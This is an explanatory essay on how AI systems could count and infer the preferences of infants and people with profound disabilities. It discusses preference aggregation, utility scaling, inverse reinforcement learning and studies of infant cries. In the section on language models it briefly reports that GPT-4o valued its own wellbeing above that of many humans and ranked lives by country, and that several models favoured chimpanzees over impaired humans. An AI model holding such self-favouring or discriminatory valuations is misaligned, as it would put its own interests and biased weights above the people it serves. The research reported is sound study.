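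The baby does worse when preferences are counted as votes than when their strengths are added up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning from human feedback, when it pools comparisons from many raters, is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that uses the order in which each person ranks the options but not how strongly they prefer one to another. If the parents and the baby each had one vote, the two parents would outvote the baby, although the baby has more than twice as much at stake as either parent.

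### Counting the child twice

A designer might include the baby's own term and leave the parents' preferences as they are. The baby's good then has a total weight of 1 + 2w, which is 2 when w is 0.5. Answering every cry wins by 2.8 to 2.0, a much larger margin than with direct counting alone.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of arithmetic in the 1970s. In his example, a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim prefer the pool because they admire athletes. If the town counts their preferences, each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference as well as their own.

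Suppose an AI on a hospital ward decides which of two babies a nurse should feed first. One has two parents with a concern of 0.5 each, and the other has been abandoned. Feeding is worth 0.5 to the loved baby and 0.9 to the abandoned one. Under double counting, the loved baby has a weight of 2, made up of 1 for itself and 0.5 from each parent, so it is fed first, by 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to 0.9. Double counting gives equal interests unequal weight, so it is incompatible with full consideration. A neighbour's resentment of a disabled man could also reduce the man's weight.

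Some of what looks like double counting is a second person's interest. A father who lies awake listening to his daughter cry is suffering too, and the sum ought to include the separate benefit of relieving him. His wish that she be comfortable for her own sake is different, because the sum already counts her comfort. If he were away and never learned about the bad night, his wish would go unfulfilled without making his experience any worse. A hedonist would ignore that wish, but a strict preference utilitarian would count it like any other preference and would see no error in giving a loved child more weight.

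Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish "welfare preferences", which concern only a person's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which include social and moral concerns. They think Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to welfare preferences. On that view, the designer should count the parents' own distress at the baby's crying but not their concern for the baby, and give the baby its own term.

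That seems the best policy in principle, but it is hard to carry out using behaviour alone. A parent who gets up at night may want to comfort the baby or may just want the crying to stop so they can sleep, and the system observes the same behaviour in either case. It might learn more from a parent who wears earplugs and still gets up when a flashing light signals that the baby is crying, because the noise isn't what is disturbing that parent.

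Removing concern for others from the parents' preferences without adding a term for the baby is a worse mistake than double counting, because it takes away the baby's only protection. It is safer to leave the parents' concern in until the baby has its own term, backed by some reliable evidence. Double counting can also return when a guardian reports the baby's preferences as well as their own.

### Setting the scale

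All the totals so far assume that 0.9 for the infant and 0.9 for a parent mean the same thing, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support that assumption. Multiplying someone's utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the preferences they represent. If a designer multiplies the baby's utilities by ten and divides its weight by ten, the AI behaves as before. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone fixes the scales. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a later version of the theorem, which cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of each person's utility has a meaning of its own.

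In the night-cry example, shrinking the infant's scale by just 15 per cent changes the answer. The infant's 0.9 becomes 0.765 and its 0.2 becomes 0.17, so answering only some cries scores higher, at 1.77 to 1.765.

A common solution is to give everyone the same range, with 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best:

u′ = (u − worst) / (best − worst)

This formula is rough but usable for adults with preferences about most things. But if a man with PIMD has only one detectable preference, for music over silence, then music gets 1 and silence gets 0, so turning on the radio counts for as much as moving one of those adults from the worst life they can imagine to the best. For a woman with no detectable preferences, the best and worst outcomes score the same, so the formula divides zero by zero.

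Suppose the designer instead sets the range from agony to perfect comfort, based on what could happen to any human body. The man's music might then be worth 0.02, which could be too little for someone whose days contain few other pleasures. His preferences are the same in both cases, so they cannot determine the choice between 1 and 0.02.

Harsanyi thought people could compare utilities by imagining themselves in another person's position with that person's tastes. He assumed that people react in much the same way once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on. That is plausible for two neighbours. For a newborn, we would also have to allow for differences in language, memory and expectations, which leaves mostly bodily feeling to compare. Cold, hunger and pain probably give a better common scale for a baby and its parents than preferences do.

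When the right scale is unknown, averaging over the possibilities can produce contradictory answers. Let k be the number that converts the infant's units into the parents' units. If the system answers every cry, the infant gains 0.7 and the parents lose 0.6 between them, so answering every cry is right when k is above about 0.86. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 3. In the parents' units, the infant's expected gain is 0.7 × 1.55, or about 1.09, which is more than 0.6, so the system should answer every cry. In the infant's units, the parents' loss is 0.6 divided by k, which is either 6 or 0.2 and averages 3.1. That is more than 0.7, so the system should let some cries pass. The two calculations use the same evidence and differ only in their units. Philosophers who compare the welfare of different species call this a version of the two-envelopes problem.

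Designers can sometimes avoid choosing a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention frameworks that allow partial comparisons between people. If designers could agree only that k lies between 0.5 and 2, they would have no answer for the ordinary night. But if waking the parents once would spare a feverish baby 0.7 and cost each of them 0.1, waking them is better whenever k is above about 0.29, which includes the whole range. Many of the most important cases are probably like this.

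Economists have also tried to aggregate preferences without a common scale. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* proposes averaging people's choices instead of their utilities, treating each person's choices as partly random. This is attractive for adults, but a baby doesn't choose between the two policies for the night, so it has no choice to include in the average.

Work on incomplete preferences fits these people better. In research on combining such preferences, including *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), a set of utility functions can represent one person, who prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. A set for the man who likes music could include functions on which it matters a little and functions on which it matters enormously. This avoids the false precision of a single number, but a system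 that required all the functions to agree would often reach no verdict about him, and someone would still have to decide what to do.

### Whose preferences Russell counts

Russell's first principle mentions only human preferences. Read literally, it doesn't count animals' preferences directly, so a machine following it would take a dog's suffering into account only because people care about dogs. The machine would directly count the very few preferences a newborn has, but not the firm likes and dislikes of a chimpanzee. The argument from marginal cases concerns whether being human should make that difference.

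In a reply that Gardels published, Russell describes a simple utilitarian AI that "maximizes the sum of utilities for the whole of humanity". This seems to count everyone directly, including infants, but his examples are Chinese and American people with different values, and he does not mention infants, adults who lack capacity, or animals. In *Human Compatible*, he mentions newborns when discussing how preferences change, but that discussion does not settle how much weight newborns should get.

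In the same reply, Russell limits how much weight a belief can have in the sum. He observes that if someone's religion required killing another person, most people would hold that the victim's right to life always takes precedence. Such a right would suit infants well, because it need not depend on how strongly the victim wants to live. But it would add something to preference satisfaction, and Russell does not extend it to infants.

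Russell's interview with 80,000 Hours may contain another exception. He said that if machines had subjective experience, it would "affect the calculation" and might mean that the whole enterprise could not go ahead. He was apparently willing to let experience matter without first asking whether any human cared about it. If that holds for machines, whose experience is speculative, it should also hold for babies and animals, whose experience is much less in doubt.

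The introduction to that interview also summarises a commercial problem from *Human Compatible*. If each person has a machine that serves only that person's preferences, people who care less about others have an advantage. If the machines are utilitarian, they will help people who are worse off instead of their owners, and few customers will want to buy one. A baby can't buy a machine, so the one in its nursery will belong to a parent, a hospital or a care company. Those buyers are likely to get a product that counts the baby mainly through their concern for it.

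### How people rank babies, impaired humans and animals

How well indirect counting protects infants and severely cognitively impaired people depends on how much other people care about them. The largest body of data on this comes from a website about driverless cars. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each scenario showed a car that was certain to kill someone, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. A full session had 13 scenarios, with characters drawn from a cast of 20 that included a baby in a stroller, a dog and a cat. To test the effect of species, the website set one to five humans against the same number of pets.

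The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones, which means that visitors chose the younger group about three times in four. In comparisons of single characters, the probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than that of sparing an adult man or woman, and the baby was spared more than any other character. The preference for humans over pets was much weaker in a group of countries mainly from Latin America and places with French influence.

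On this evidence, a system that took its weights from public opinion would give babies more than full consideration in a car crash, because it would value their lives above adults' lives. In 2017, the German ethics commission on automated driving instead prohibited distinctions based on personal features such as age. The same visitors also showed weaker preferences for athletes over overweight people and for executives over homeless people. A system that copied their concern for babies would probably copy those preferences too.

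The experiment has two large gaps for this question. None of the characters Awad and colleagues list has a cognitive impairment. Visitors also give up nothing when they spare a baby on a screen, whereas the night-cry example depends on how much sleep people will give up. Someone who would always save the baby from the car might still have a w of 0.3.

The best evidence on people with cognitive impairments comes from Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022). *Humans first* asked Americans which of two individuals should get a life-saving medicine when there was only enough for one. The candidates were chimpanzees and humans with mental impairments, at either a lower or a higher level of ability. Those at the lower level had only rudimentary communication, were not self-aware and could not plan. The instructions stressed that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had the same mental capacities,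 and that all four kinds of individual could suffer equally. The study recruited 296 people and analysed the answers of 250. Most of those excluded had rated the chimpanzees' abilities lower than the matching humans'. Including everyone produced the same pattern.

| First candidate | Second candidate | Save the first | Equally right | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, lower ability | Chimpanzee, lower ability | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
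| Human, lower ability | Chimpanzee, higher ability | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Human, higher ability | Chimpanzee, lower ability | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Human, higher ability | Chimpanzee, higher ability | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% |
| Human, higher ability | Human, lower ability | 32.4% | 67.2% | 0.4% |

Two-thirds of the participants would save a human over a chimpanzee even when the human was more cognitively impaired. Indirect counting therefore gives impaired people strong protection when they compete with animals, but less when they compete with other humans. When both individuals were human, most participants thought it equally right to save either one, but nearly a third favoured the abler person and almost nobody favoured the more impaired one. A system that added up these answers would put the impaired person second every time, because the majority's answers would favour neither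 person and the minority's would decide the result. Impaired people also compete with other humans for beds, staff and equipment far more often than they compete with chimpanzees.

In a second experiment, with 253 participants, Caviola and colleagues included humans and chimpanzees, some with typical human abilities and some with greater ones. Support for saving the human fell to 53.3 per cent when the chimpanzee had greater abilities than the human, and 28.9 per cent chose the chimpanzee. When both were human, 51.4 per cent favoured the one with greater abilities.

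These are answers to short, stylised vignettes. The researchers stress that they do not believe any group of humans has exactly the same capacities as an animal, and that they equated them only for the experiment. But earlier work suggests a similar pattern. Faunalytics' *How People Value The Lives Of Animals Relative To Humans* summarises experiments in which people found it more acceptable to harm intelligent chimpanzees than severely impaired humans, and more acceptable to harm puppies with a great capacity for suffering than patients in a vegetative state who could feel nothing.

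People may acquire much of this priority for humans as they grow up. An earlier study asked 249 American children aged five to nine and 224 adults to choose between saving humans and saving dogs or pigs, in varying numbers, from sinking boats. On a scale where 0 means no bias and about 15 means always saving the humans, adults scored 9.89 and children 0.24 when the animals were dogs, and 12.30 and 4.58 when they were pigs. *Becoming speciesist*, by Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, followed this up in the United States and Spain with dilemmas about humans and monkeys of varying cognitive capacity, to test whether children care less than adults about species or about ability. If much of the adult preference comes from culture, culture could also weaken it, and anyone who depended on that preference would lose protection.

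### How language models rank them

Language models learn from what people write and from what raters approve, so their answers might reflect the public's concern for impaired humans. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave the medicine dilemmas to seven models and sampled each answer 50 times. The models answered on the same seven-point scale as the human participants, on which 4 means it is equally right to save either.

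When choosing between saving a human and a chimpanzee of equal ability, all seven models chose 4, the neutral midpoint of the 7-point scale. When the human was impaired and the chimpanzee was more able, with 7 meaning definitely saving the chimpanzee, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 7.00, Qwen3 6.80, GPT-4o 6.26, Grok 3 6.20 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 5.86. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 4. People in the 2022 experiment averaged 2.65, clearly favoring the impaired person. When the choice was between two humans, with 1 meaning definitely saving the more able one, people averaged 3.24, Llama 4 Maverick was neutral, and the other six models averaged between 1.00 and 2.36.

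Most of these models' answers did not reflect the concern that protects impaired people in the surveys. This is more surprising given the other results from Jotautaitė and colleagues. In the sinking-boat dilemmas, the same models nearly always saved one human over as many as a hundred dogs or pigs, and their scores of 13.4 to 15 were well above those of adults. Someone who tested only these dilemmas would conclude that the models put humans first. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models give weight to cognitive capacity, which they normally associate with humans. If so, the models' preference for humans would stop protecting someone with PIMD as soon as a user described their condition.

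This evidence is limited. The dilemmas emphasize ability, and a model might have given as much weight to an irrelevant trait if the text had emphasized that instead. The questionnaires were probably in the training data. The study did not include infants. Developers have since replaced all seven models with much more capable ones.

Newer work suggests that models' rankings of lives vary with model size and possibly with setting. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a range of models on up to 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios each and measured how far their preferences on nine factors, including species and age, were from the human averages. Larger models were closer to those averages, which is mildly reassuring about how they would treat babies, whom the human participants favoured. But the measure combines all nine factors, so a model could come closer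 overall without coming closer on species.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) used a method that could measure a model's concern for any group. It asks a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, fits a utility curve to "N units" of each good, and calculates how many units of one good equal a given amount of another. GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of many humans. No developer would have chosen these exchange rates, so it is risky to assume that the rate for a disabled person's life is sensible. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) adapted the method to test whether such rankings change with the context in which a model works. It used 50 outcomes, including human lives in seven world regions and several kinds of animal welfare. Dividing lives by age and cognitive ability in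 the same design would fill a gap by measuring concern for infants and severely cognitively impaired people.

Even then, the result would only be answers to questions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) criticizes earlier animal welfare tests for scoring what models write rather than what they do with tools. The same criticism applies to questions about who should get the medicine. A more informative test for infants would give a model control of a simulated baby monitor, vary how much the parents seemed to care, and count how many cries the model did not respond to.

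## Inferring what someone wants from weak or ambiguous behaviour

To count a baby directly, a home system needs some estimate of what the baby wants. Apart from what adults tell it, its only evidence is the baby's behaviour. Most methods of learning preferences assume that people usually choose what they prefer, and do so more reliably when the difference matters more to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the standard formula, which AI researchers call Boltzmann rationality after a distribution in statistical mechanics:

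P(c) ∝ exp(β × U(c))

P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, and U(c) is the option's utility to them, or its expected utility if the outcome is uncertain. The function exp raises e, about 2.72, to the power in brackets. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so each option's probability is its exp value divided by the total for all the options. β measures how reliably the person's choices match their preferences. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to choosing the best option every time.

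### How much a choice reveals

A parent holds out a spoon of banana and a spoon of pear at every meal, and a camera records which one a nine-month-old leans towards. The system considers two hypotheses, that she prefers banana by 1 unit of utility and that she prefers pear by 1 unit, and gives them even odds at the start. Under either hypothesis, she is exp(β) times as likely to choose the food she prefers as the other one. Each choice of banana therefore multiplies the odds that she prefers banana by exp(β), and each choice of pear divides them by exp(β). The resulting odds in favour of the food she has chosen more often depend only on its lead, n, which is how many more times she has chosen it than the other. Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so exp(βn) must be at least 19.

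| β | How often she takes the food she prefers | Lead needed for 95% confidence | Average number of meals to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 6 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 55% | 15 | 150 |
| 0 | 50% | None is enough | Never |

Halving β roughly quadruples the number of meals needed, because less reliable choices require a larger lead and build it more slowly. At three meals a day, 150 meals take 50 days, and a baby's tastes can change in that time.

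Large amounts of data can make up for a lot of noise. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Google Maps learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Nobody will ever have that many observations of one baby. A developer could pool data from many babies' meals, but the result would describe babies in general. For an individual baby, it would serve as a prior, the probabilities a system starts with before it has any evidence about her.

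For the least consistent choosers, the system's answer depends mostly on its prior. If most babies prefer pear, the system might start with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of pear. A baby who prefers banana can overturn this at β = 2 with a lead of three instead of two. At β = 0.2 she needs a lead of 26, which takes about 260 meals, or nearly three months, because her lead grows on average by only about one banana every ten meals. A lead of one raises the system's probability that she prefers banana from 10 per cent to 12.

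For a commercial product, the developer will usually choose that prior. Even odds aren't neutral, because they depend on which hypotheses the developer lists. A developer who had added "she leans towards whichever spoon is on her right" would have started with different odds. Parents could set the prior and would often do it well, though their own wish for quiet may influence what they report. For hunger, cold and pain, what is true of most babies is probably the best starting point, but it is a poor one for a man with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) whose signals are unlike anyone else's.

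*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how well AI models can infer preferences from general knowledge alone. Each model received three recordings of simulated household tasks, then a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a new room. It had to name the unstated preference, for example that this person washes fruit before cutting it. GPT-5.5, working from written logs of the scenes, was right 85 per cent of the time with the recordings and 50 per cent without them. For preferences about how to handle things and where to put them, it scored 92 per cent with the recordings and 82 per cent without, because common sense supplies a good default. For preferences about the order of tasks, it scored 78 per cent with the recordings and 19 per cent without.

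When someone's behaviour reveals almost nothing, a system is in nearly the same position as in the condition without recordings, where it does well as long as the person is typical. The benchmark also assumes a competent user, since every recording shows someone carrying out household tasks properly. A newer model would probably score higher, but it couldn't extract information that the behaviour doesn't contain. It would be more useful for the system to show carers its starting assumption beside its conclusion. A parent told there is an 88 per cent chance that their child prefers pear could then see that the system started at 90 per cent, and that the child's behaviour barely changed the estimate.

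### Unreliable choices and weak preferences

The banana calculation treated β as known. But β and utility appear in the formula only as a product, so a baby with β = 2 and a utility gap of 1 behaves exactly like one with β = 0.2 and a gap of 10. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers cannot identify β without some reward they already know, and that the usual model sets it to 1.

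Setting β to 1 by default penalises clumsy people. If a baby takes banana 55 per cent of the time, the system infers a utility gap of 0.2. But if her true β is 0.2, the gap is really 1, and the system has wrongly treated unreliable choices as a weak preference. If it then adds her utilities to those of her parents, whose β really is 1, her preference gets a fifth of the influence it should have, even though nobody has lowered her weight in the sum.

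In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) use calibration to estimate β, which represents how reliably a person's choices match their preferences. They tell a person which coloured squares on a grid are worth most, ask for choices that fit those values, and measure how reliably the person succeeds. A baby can't follow these instructions. The nearest substitute is to take a want that nobody doubts, such as a hungry baby's preference for milk over water, and count how often she turns to the milk. But she may express hunger far more reliably than a taste for banana. In someone with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD), β may also change within a day, after a seizure or a dose of medicine.

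Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when someone makes a poor choice, the likelihood of their true preferences falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. In the banana example, a system that assumes β = 2 for a baby whose β is really 0.2 will stop when one option leads by two. It will be 98 per cent confident but wrong 40 per cent of the time. Ghosal and colleagues advise developers who cannot estimate β well to underestimate it rather than overestimate it. This is sensible for infants too, but a lower β gives the prior still more influence, so someone should examine the prior first. Ghosal and colleagues also found that for very unreliable people, a comparison between two options can be more informative than a demonstration. Offering a baby two spoons may therefore reveal more than watching her play.

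Knowing β would still leave some ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour identifies rewards only up to a term that depends on the person's situation. An observer may therefore be unable to tell whether someone chooses an act for its own sake or for the situation it leads to. A baby who sucks a dummy may like the sucking or the calm that follows, and rocking her would give her only the calm. Watching her in more varied situations can often show which she wants.

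### Why watching longer does not solve the problem

More observation does not help with the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified. They drop the noisy-choice formula and allow any "planner", meaning whatever process turns a person's wants into actions, including all its biases. They also give the observer perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any set of wants fits the behaviour if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. Three extreme explanations always fit:

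- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the behaviour.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that these three explanations are among the simplest available. A believable account of a person is longer because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Reversing both the wants and the planner in any explanation also gives another of about the same length, with opposite wants. An observer therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and cannot get these from observation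 alone.

All three explanations are absurd for an adult buying lunch, but less so for infants and people with PIMD. When something brushes a newborn's cheek, the newborn turns and opens its mouth by reflex, probably without wanting the particular thing that touched it. That is close to the first explanation. The second would imply that someone who spends an afternoon compulsively biting their hand wants to do so. The third resembles what happens to some people with cerebral palsy, whose involuntary movements get worse when they try to reach for something, so an arm can swing away from the cup they want. An observer who did not know about the condition could conclude that they disliked the drink.

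Armstrong's later post *Figuring out what Alice wants* explains why people nevertheless manage to understand each other. In his example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and want to lose to him. Her other behaviour, such as how she responds to his flirting and what she confesses to her friends, settles the question only for observers who assume that she is a normal human being. A non-human Alice could want Bob and still act in every situation exactly as someone who loved money would. Armstrong concludes that learning values is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a machine could use the large set of assumptions that people share about one another.

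Shared assumptions about what behaviour means seem to work fairly well for infants. Adults mostly agree that a baby who grimaces at lemon dislikes it, although how accurately they interpret cries is an empirical question. These assumptions work less well for people with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD). A laugh can be part of a seizure. A stranger who took such a laugh for enjoyment would be badly wrong, and a system trained on strangers' judgements would repeat the mistake.

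In the comments on the post, one reader objects that people's methods of inferring preferences are as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agrees that identifying the methods is no easier, but thinks it can be done by looking inside the mind for the situations a person imagines and the labels of "better" or "worse" they give them. Armstrong concedes that doing this with neuroscience is mostly science fiction for now. There would also be little to find in a newborn, who probably imagines few situations.

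Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope to supply the missing assumptions through resource rationality, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A system that assumes this can infer a goal from a failed plan. For example, it can infer that a child who crawls to the wrong side of the sofa still wants the ball but didn't make the effort to remember where it rolled. The approach suits one-year-olds surprisingly well in cases like this, but it also gives more weight to choices that people make after longer deliberation, and infants make hardly any of those. Armstrong and Mindermann also object that related ideas explain a person's oddities as good solutions to evolutionary problems, and so assume that people want roughly what evolution selected for.

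### What counts as an error in an infant

Other researchers specify possible errors in advance and have the system infer which ones a person is making. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) adds two kinds of error to the noisy-choice formula. One is false belief, such as walking to a noodle shop without knowing it has closed. The other is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but then take the $100 on day 30.

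Evans and colleagues' main example is a walk to lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. She is "naive", because she did not foresee the temptation. Beth has the same tastes but is "sophisticated", so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues then present someone who ends up with doughnuts on two days out of three and takes the long route to the café on the other. A model that does not account for impatience infers a preference for doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Their model gives a 59 per cent probability that the person prefers the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges agreed that the person does.

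The system can find only the errors that its designers have described. It needs priors over beliefs, impatience and noise as well as utilities, and Evans and colleagues used uniform priors within limits they chose. They judged their results by whether ordinary people drew the same conclusions, and they list finding a better standard as a priority. Human judgement is a good enough standard for a man choosing lunch, but a weaker one for a ten-month-old who kicks off her blanket at one in the morning and has cold hands by four, since at least four explanations fit her behaviour.

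| Why she kicked it off | Where this enters the model | What the heating should do |
|---|---|---|
| She was hot and did not know the room would cool | False belief | Warm the room before four |
| She was hot and gave the later cold little weight | Impatience | Depends on how much the later cold should count |
| Her legs moved in her sleep | Noise | Warm the room before four |
| She likes a cool cot | Utility | Stay off |

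A baby who ignores the cold may not mind it, or she may be making an error. An adult could say later which explanation was right. Evans and colleagues mention a smoker who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. The wish and the regret identify the smoking as an error. A baby has no such wishes or regrets about her own behaviour. Some of her errors are still visible. If she reaches for a ball, knocks it away and reaches again, her persistence shows both what she wanted and that she failed to get it. But nothing she does shows that she was wrong to ignore the cold. A designer who calls that an error is judging that cold hands are bad for her. This is reasonable, but it is a judgement about her welfare, and the designer could have made it without learning any of her preferences.

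### People with few actions to learn from

A woman with PIMD can turn her head to the left but not to the right. Her carer puts water on her left and juice on her right, and a camera records which one she looks at. She looks at the water ten times out of ten. With β = 2 and a utility gap of 1, the system calculates odds of about 485 million to one that she prefers water. These looks should not change the odds, because she could not have looked at the juice, and more trials would only increase the system's unfounded confidence.

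*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies this kind of mistake, in which a machine is wrong about what a person could have done. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts without noticing a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, some mistakes about the available options did no harm on average, but the worst shifted the robot's beliefs towards the opposite of what the person wanted. This happened when the robot wrongly assumed that the person's best option was available, and the options it assumed otherwise overlapped only in part with the real ones.

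Swapping the juice and the water would quickly expose the mistake of reading her habit of looking left as a preference for one drink, if somebody thought to do it. A system could make such swaps routinely and include "she always looks left" among its hypotheses. A limited range of actions is harder to compensate for. A man whose only clear signals are tensing and relaxing can give at most one yes-or-no answer at a time. Distinguishing eight possible causes of discomfort takes at least three reliable answers, and he can answer only about causes that somebody has thought to test.

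Fatigue further limits the number of answers, even for people with no cognitive impairment. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should move and behave around them. A full set of paired comparisons required 153 answers, but participants gave only about 41 within the 30-minute limit the researchers set to prevent extreme fatigue. When participants described their reactions in their own words, they finished in just over six minutes, and a language model turned remarks such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" into rules for the robot. This is an improvement for people who can talk or type, but the method almost necessarily requires a competent user. The study required proficiency in English and a high school diploma or equivalent, and participants averaged 33.9 out of 35 on a scale of cognitive function.

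*Control Without Control* (2026) describes assistive robots for people with motor impairments that act on their own and adjust to indirect cues in the person's behaviour instead of waiting for commands. Such cues require less of the user than commands do, and are closer to what a baby or a man with profound intellectual and multiple disabilities (PIMD) could provide. But designers still have to decide what each cue means, and they cannot check by asking either of them.

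### Whether alignment needs language

The philosopher LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. LaCroix is mainly concerned with whether machines have language, but communication needs two parties, so if the argument is right, it seems to rule out robust alignment with anyone who has no language.

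1. Aligning an AI is a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on another's behalf.
2. Such problems come from one party having information that the other lacks, more than from conflicting goals.
3. Language is the only system flexible enough to convey information to any degree of detail.

Economic theory supports the second step. If an employer knew everything a selfish employee knew and did, the employer could write a contract that controlled the employee perfectly. Two parties with identical goals, meanwhile, can still fail. If both win a prize only when one guesses the number the other is thinking of, their shared wish to win does not help the guesser. LaCroix adds that inferring values from behaviour is too ambiguous, and too slow when the stakes are high, whereas asking is quick.

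Newborns look like a counterexample to LaCroix's argument, because parents look after them reasonably well without a word from them. LaCroix can give two replies. The first, which the paper already accepts, is that simple signals are enough to align simple values. A baby wants one of very few things, such as milk, warmth or company, and a parent who guesses wrong can guess again. The second is that caring for a newborn does involve language, since parents learn from midwives, books and each other. This is true, but it weakens the conclusion to the claim that someone, not necessarily the baby, must be able to talk about the baby's needs.

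The argument fits worse when the decision is complicated, such as whether a woman with PIMD should have the risky operation on her spine. Following LaCroix's second step, we would look for information that she has and her surgeon lacks, but she has no hidden view about the operation. The assistance game likewise assumes that the human knows what they want, but here nobody does. Better communication therefore wouldn't solve the problem, and language would solve it only by first making her able to form a view.

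Lack of language does the most harm when someone is in pain. A man with toothache who cannot use language may be the only person who knows that something hurts. One sentence could tell the people around him, but without it he may spend weeks biting his hand while they try changing his diet, his chair and his medication. A carer who has learned that he tugs his left ear when a tooth hurts can recognise the problem, but this helps him only while that carer stays in the job.

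## What studies of infants and people with profound disabilities have found

A baby can signal pain by crying, and many parents believe they can learn to tell a hungry cry from a lonely one. If these parents are right, a home AI system with a microphone might learn the difference too.

### What a cry reveals

In *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*, Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues (2023) tested this belief on an unusually large scale. They recorded 24 healthy babies in their bedrooms in and around Saint-Étienne, France, for 48 hours at a time, at up to four ages between 15 days and three and a half months. They obtained 39,201 usable cries from about 3,600 hours of recordings, and the cries lasted less than a second on average.

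Newborns can't say why they are crying, so the researchers labelled each bout of crying by what stopped it. Parents wrote down what they thought the cause was, what they tried and what worked. If feeding stopped the crying, the researchers labelled it as hunger, even if the parents had thought otherwise. The parents' guess matched the label in 75 per cent of cases. The researchers kept cries from hunger, isolation and discomfort, such as cold or a full nappy. They left out cries with an unknown cause and the 95 that parents had put down to pain.

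The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on ten acoustic features such as pitch and roughness, and tested it on cries from other recording sessions. They also recruited 248 adults, half of them parents. Each adult got to know the cries of one unfamiliar baby, then judged new cries from the same baby. In the first experiment, the adults practised by rating how hungry, lonely or uncomfortable the baby sounded. In the second, they guessed the cause of 69 cries and learned the right answer after each guess.

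| What they had to identify | Who or what judged | Correct | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the cry | Classifier trained on all the babies | 36% | 33% |
| Cause of the cry | Classifier trained on the same baby | 38% | 33% |
| Cause of the cry | 146 adults, after rating practice cries | 34.8% | 33% |
| Cause of the cry | 102 adults, after practice with answers | 35.4% | 33% |
| Which of four ages | Classifier | 40% | 25% |
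| Which of 24 babies | Classifier | 28% | 4% |

Parents did no better than other adults. Training the classifier on a single baby hardly improved it, which counts against the idea that each baby has its own code that its family can learn. That result is very uncertain, though, because there were few recordings of each baby. The listeners were also strangers who heard short, isolated cries. A mother who has heard whole bouts of crying for three months and knows when the baby last ate might do better.

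An accuracy of 36 per cent is nearly useless for a home system. If the three causes are equally common, the probability that a baby is hungry rises only from 33 per cent to about 36 when the classifier attributes a cry to hunger. A record of feeding times would almost certainly be more useful.

Some of the labels were probably wrong, which would lower any classifier's score. A parent who feeds a baby also holds it, so a lonely baby may stop crying when breastfed and be recorded as hungry. When Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues used the parents' opinions as labels instead, the classifier scored 35 per cent, so the choice of label made little difference. However, both kinds of label depended on the same adults.

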